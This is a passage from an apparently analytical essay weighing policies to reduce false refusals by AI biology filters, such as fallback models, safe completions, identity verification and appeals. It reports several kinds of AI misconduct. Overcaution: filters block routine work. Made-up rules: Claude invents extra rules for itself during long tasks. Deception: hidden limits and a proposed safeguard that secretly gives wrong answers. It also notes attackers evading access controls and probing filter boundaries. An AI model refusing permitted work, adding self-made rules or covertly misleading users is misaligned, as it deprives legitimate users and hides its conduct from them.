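Two assumptions in the case favour the rule. The first is the ratio of pupils to attackers, which I made up. If a filter blocks 100 million harmless questions for every real attacker, the first number in the table rises from 0.024 to 24. The second is that the rule stops the attacker. LatchBio's concealed hazards often got through, and if a rule misses half the attackers, all the thresholds double. People also get around other barriers. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude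 for bioweapons research* (2026) mentions at least five cases in which suspected bad actors evaded Claude's regional access controls.

### Comparing the policies

The pupils lose time because the filter can't tell them from the attacker and they have no quick way around a mistaken block. The policies below each address one of these problems, and each places the burden on different people.

| Policy | Who pays | Who gains | What risk remains |
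|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | Researchers who need the stronger model, and users charged for both attempts | Learners, and anyone without a substitute | An attacker still gets the weaker model's help |
| Narrower classifier | The company, in expert time | Students, patients and clinicians | The filter may miss more dangerous requests |
| Answers without operational detail | Laboratory workers who need the steps | People who want an explanation | An attacker may piece together several general answers |
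| Verification open to individuals | Applicants, in time and privacy | Unaffiliated researchers | Stolen identities, and qualified people with bad intentions |
| Supervised access for schools | Schools and teachers | Pupils, and teachers planning practical classes | Small for textbook biology, larger if pupils share the account |
| Clear notices and appeals | The company, in reviewers' time | Anyone wrongly blocked | Attackers learn where the boundary is |

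Fallback to a weaker model is probably the easiest way to help the pupils. If each of them loses half a minute instead of five, their total loss falls from 8,300 hours to about 830, and the attacker gets only what he could already get from the weaker model. It does little for a virologist, who wanted Fable because it was stronger. Developers could make fallback fairer by charging only for the answer the user receives. They could also turn it on by default in their programming interfaces, so that a tutoring app would have it unless someone turned it off.

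A company can narrow a classifier by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it more lenient, but leniency adds risk. Progress on telling requests apart has been limited outside elementary questions. Across the 16 combinations of model and software that LatchBio tested, those that refused more routine work also tended to refuse more tasks with hidden hazards (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the stricter products were reacting to the same surface wording in both kinds of task.

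Asking a model to judge a task's risk, as an alternative to using a filter, seems so far to catch a few more hazards but cause many more false refusals. LatchBio tested this by asking agents whether a task should be accepted, instead of asking them to do it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one set-up, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was asked to do them. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary.

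### Answering without the dangerous details

OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older training taught models to answer a request fully if it was acceptable and refuse it otherwise. OpenAI now bases training on the safety and helpfulness of the answer. It penalises answers that break its safety rules, more heavily for serious breaches, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A user who asks how a virus enters cells should get an explanation. If the user asks for a protocol that could help make a weapon, the model should give general information and say clearly that it has left out the rest.

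General answers without actionable details suit learners, who mostly want to understand something. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues on how people rate refusals, such answers also annoyed people much less than flat refusals did. But they don't help much in a laboratory. The worker on OpenAI's forum who wanted a sequencing protocol needed the exact steps that ChatGPT withheld, and an explanation of sequencing could not have replaced them.

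Safe completions also work only if the question reaches the model. In LatchBio's test, a filter caused most of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks by blocking the request before the model could answer. OpenAI could send borderline requests to the model with an instruction to stay general, and keep the hard block for clearly dangerous ones. An attacker might then combine many general answers, so the company would still need to watch for patterns across conversations.

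### Verifying individuals

Anthropic already verifies individuals in cybersecurity. According to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws, can apply on their own for Defense Access, the first of three tiers introduced in October 2026. This tier covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers, which allow offensive testing.

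Individual applicants need a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. They must describe their security work, use multi-factor authentication and let Anthropic keep their data. In October Anthropic aimed to decide within seven business days, but by early December it had cut the target for Defense Access to two days. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

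A bug bounty hunter with a $20 Pro plan can get Mythos with looser cybersecurity safeguards and pay for use with credits, but a virologist with the same plan can't get looser biology safeguards, because Anthropic's biology programme appears to admit only organisations. Joining the cybersecurity programme wouldn't help her, since every tier of it keeps the biology safeguards.

There are reasons to treat biology and software security differently. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but a pandemic can't be stopped that quickly. Defensive work is also harder to separate from attack in biology, where a vaccine developer may have to grow the pathogen. Still, some biology could go into a first tier for individuals without much trouble. Good candidates include the Taiwanese virologist's question about acidity inside infected cells and choosing protein fragments for a vaccine from a published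 genome. Access to work on making a virus spread more easily could stay limited to organisations.

Verification is a modest burden for applicants who use AI often. Someone who loses twenty minutes a week to blocks recovers an hour spent on the application in three weeks. A pupil who loses five minutes once would never recover that hour, so verification does not solve the problem for pupils. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. A patient reading about her own genetic disease, for example, might reasonably not want her questions linked to her passport.

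Identity checks are also only a partial defence. People can use stolen identities, and the scientists Anthropic cut off in September appear to have been trained professionals, some of whom might have passed a check under their real names. But verified accounts would let Anthropic review each person's work as a whole and make it harder for a banned person to return with a new email address.

### Schools, notices and appeals

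None of the main access schemes at Anthropic or OpenAI is designed for schools. A scheme for schools could work through a school account, with a teacher as the responsible adult, so that pupils wouldn't have to hand over identity documents. The filter could allow everything on the syllabus, including ordinary practical classes whose instructions resemble laboratory protocols.

Whether teacher supervision is worthwhile depends on how many blocks remain. If 1,000 pupils each lost five minutes a month, a school would lose 83 pupil-hours, easily enough to justify five hours of a teacher's time each month. If a narrower filter cut those blocks by 85%, the loss would fall to about 12 hours, and supervision would barely be worth the teacher's time. Supervision would also do nothing for independent learners, who have the fewest substitutes.

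Clear notices help everyone, as Anthropic learned from a mistake outside biology. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its hidden limits on AI development work on 10 June, shortly after Fable's launch, and promised to tell users when it blocked or rerouted a request. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, admitted it had been wrong not to inform users.

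Hidden limits are worse than refusals because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's list of experimental safeguards for biology includes one in which a system that detects harmful use secretly slows down or gives useless or wrong information. The Forum concedes that this could "severely mislead legitimate users" if applied to the wrong people. A refusal deprives a student of at most the value of the answer, but a deliberately wrong answer about a drug or a laboratory chemical could do her far more harm.

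Some unhelpful answers come without a notice because no classifier has fired. For example, Infobae reports that Claude sometimes invents extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic has found this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Until it fixes the problem, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review its rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

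An appeal would do more than a notice. Users could press a button to have a person review a blocked question, and the company could retrain its filter on the mistakes. If users appealed 10,000 blocks a week and each took three minutes to review, the company would need about a dozen full-time reviewers, some of them biologists. Anthropic, which was preparing for a stock market listing in September, could afford that. The review would come too late to help a pupil with her homework, but a researcher who was blocked on the same subject every day would benefit for months.

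Appeals would require staff to read conversations that users might prefer to keep private, so users should decide whether to appeal. Attackers could also use appeals, or very detailed notices, to work out what gets through. A notice that names the subject, such as virology, reveals much less than one that names the word that triggered the block.

### Moving some of the cost away from users

The policies above apply inside the chatbot, but other defences put the cost on other people. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, thinks no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends several layers, including checks on the materials an attacker would have to buy. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million of government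 money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Taxpayers and the two companies pay for the lab, without any loss of time for students.

Layers like these also change the calculation for the pupils. If these layers would stop half of all attackers without the chatbot's filter, the filter prevents half as much harm, and the thresholds in the pupils table double. That would strengthen the case for looser filters on dual-use questions, where the decision is closest.

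Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most obvious example of a policy that shifts the cost. Suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, so the cost falls on them and on the laboratories that order from them, not on a pupil asking an AI model about cells. However, the Frontier Model Forum pointed out in its brief that the law did not require screening at the time and that some suppliers didn't do it. An attacker whom one supplier turned away could order from another.
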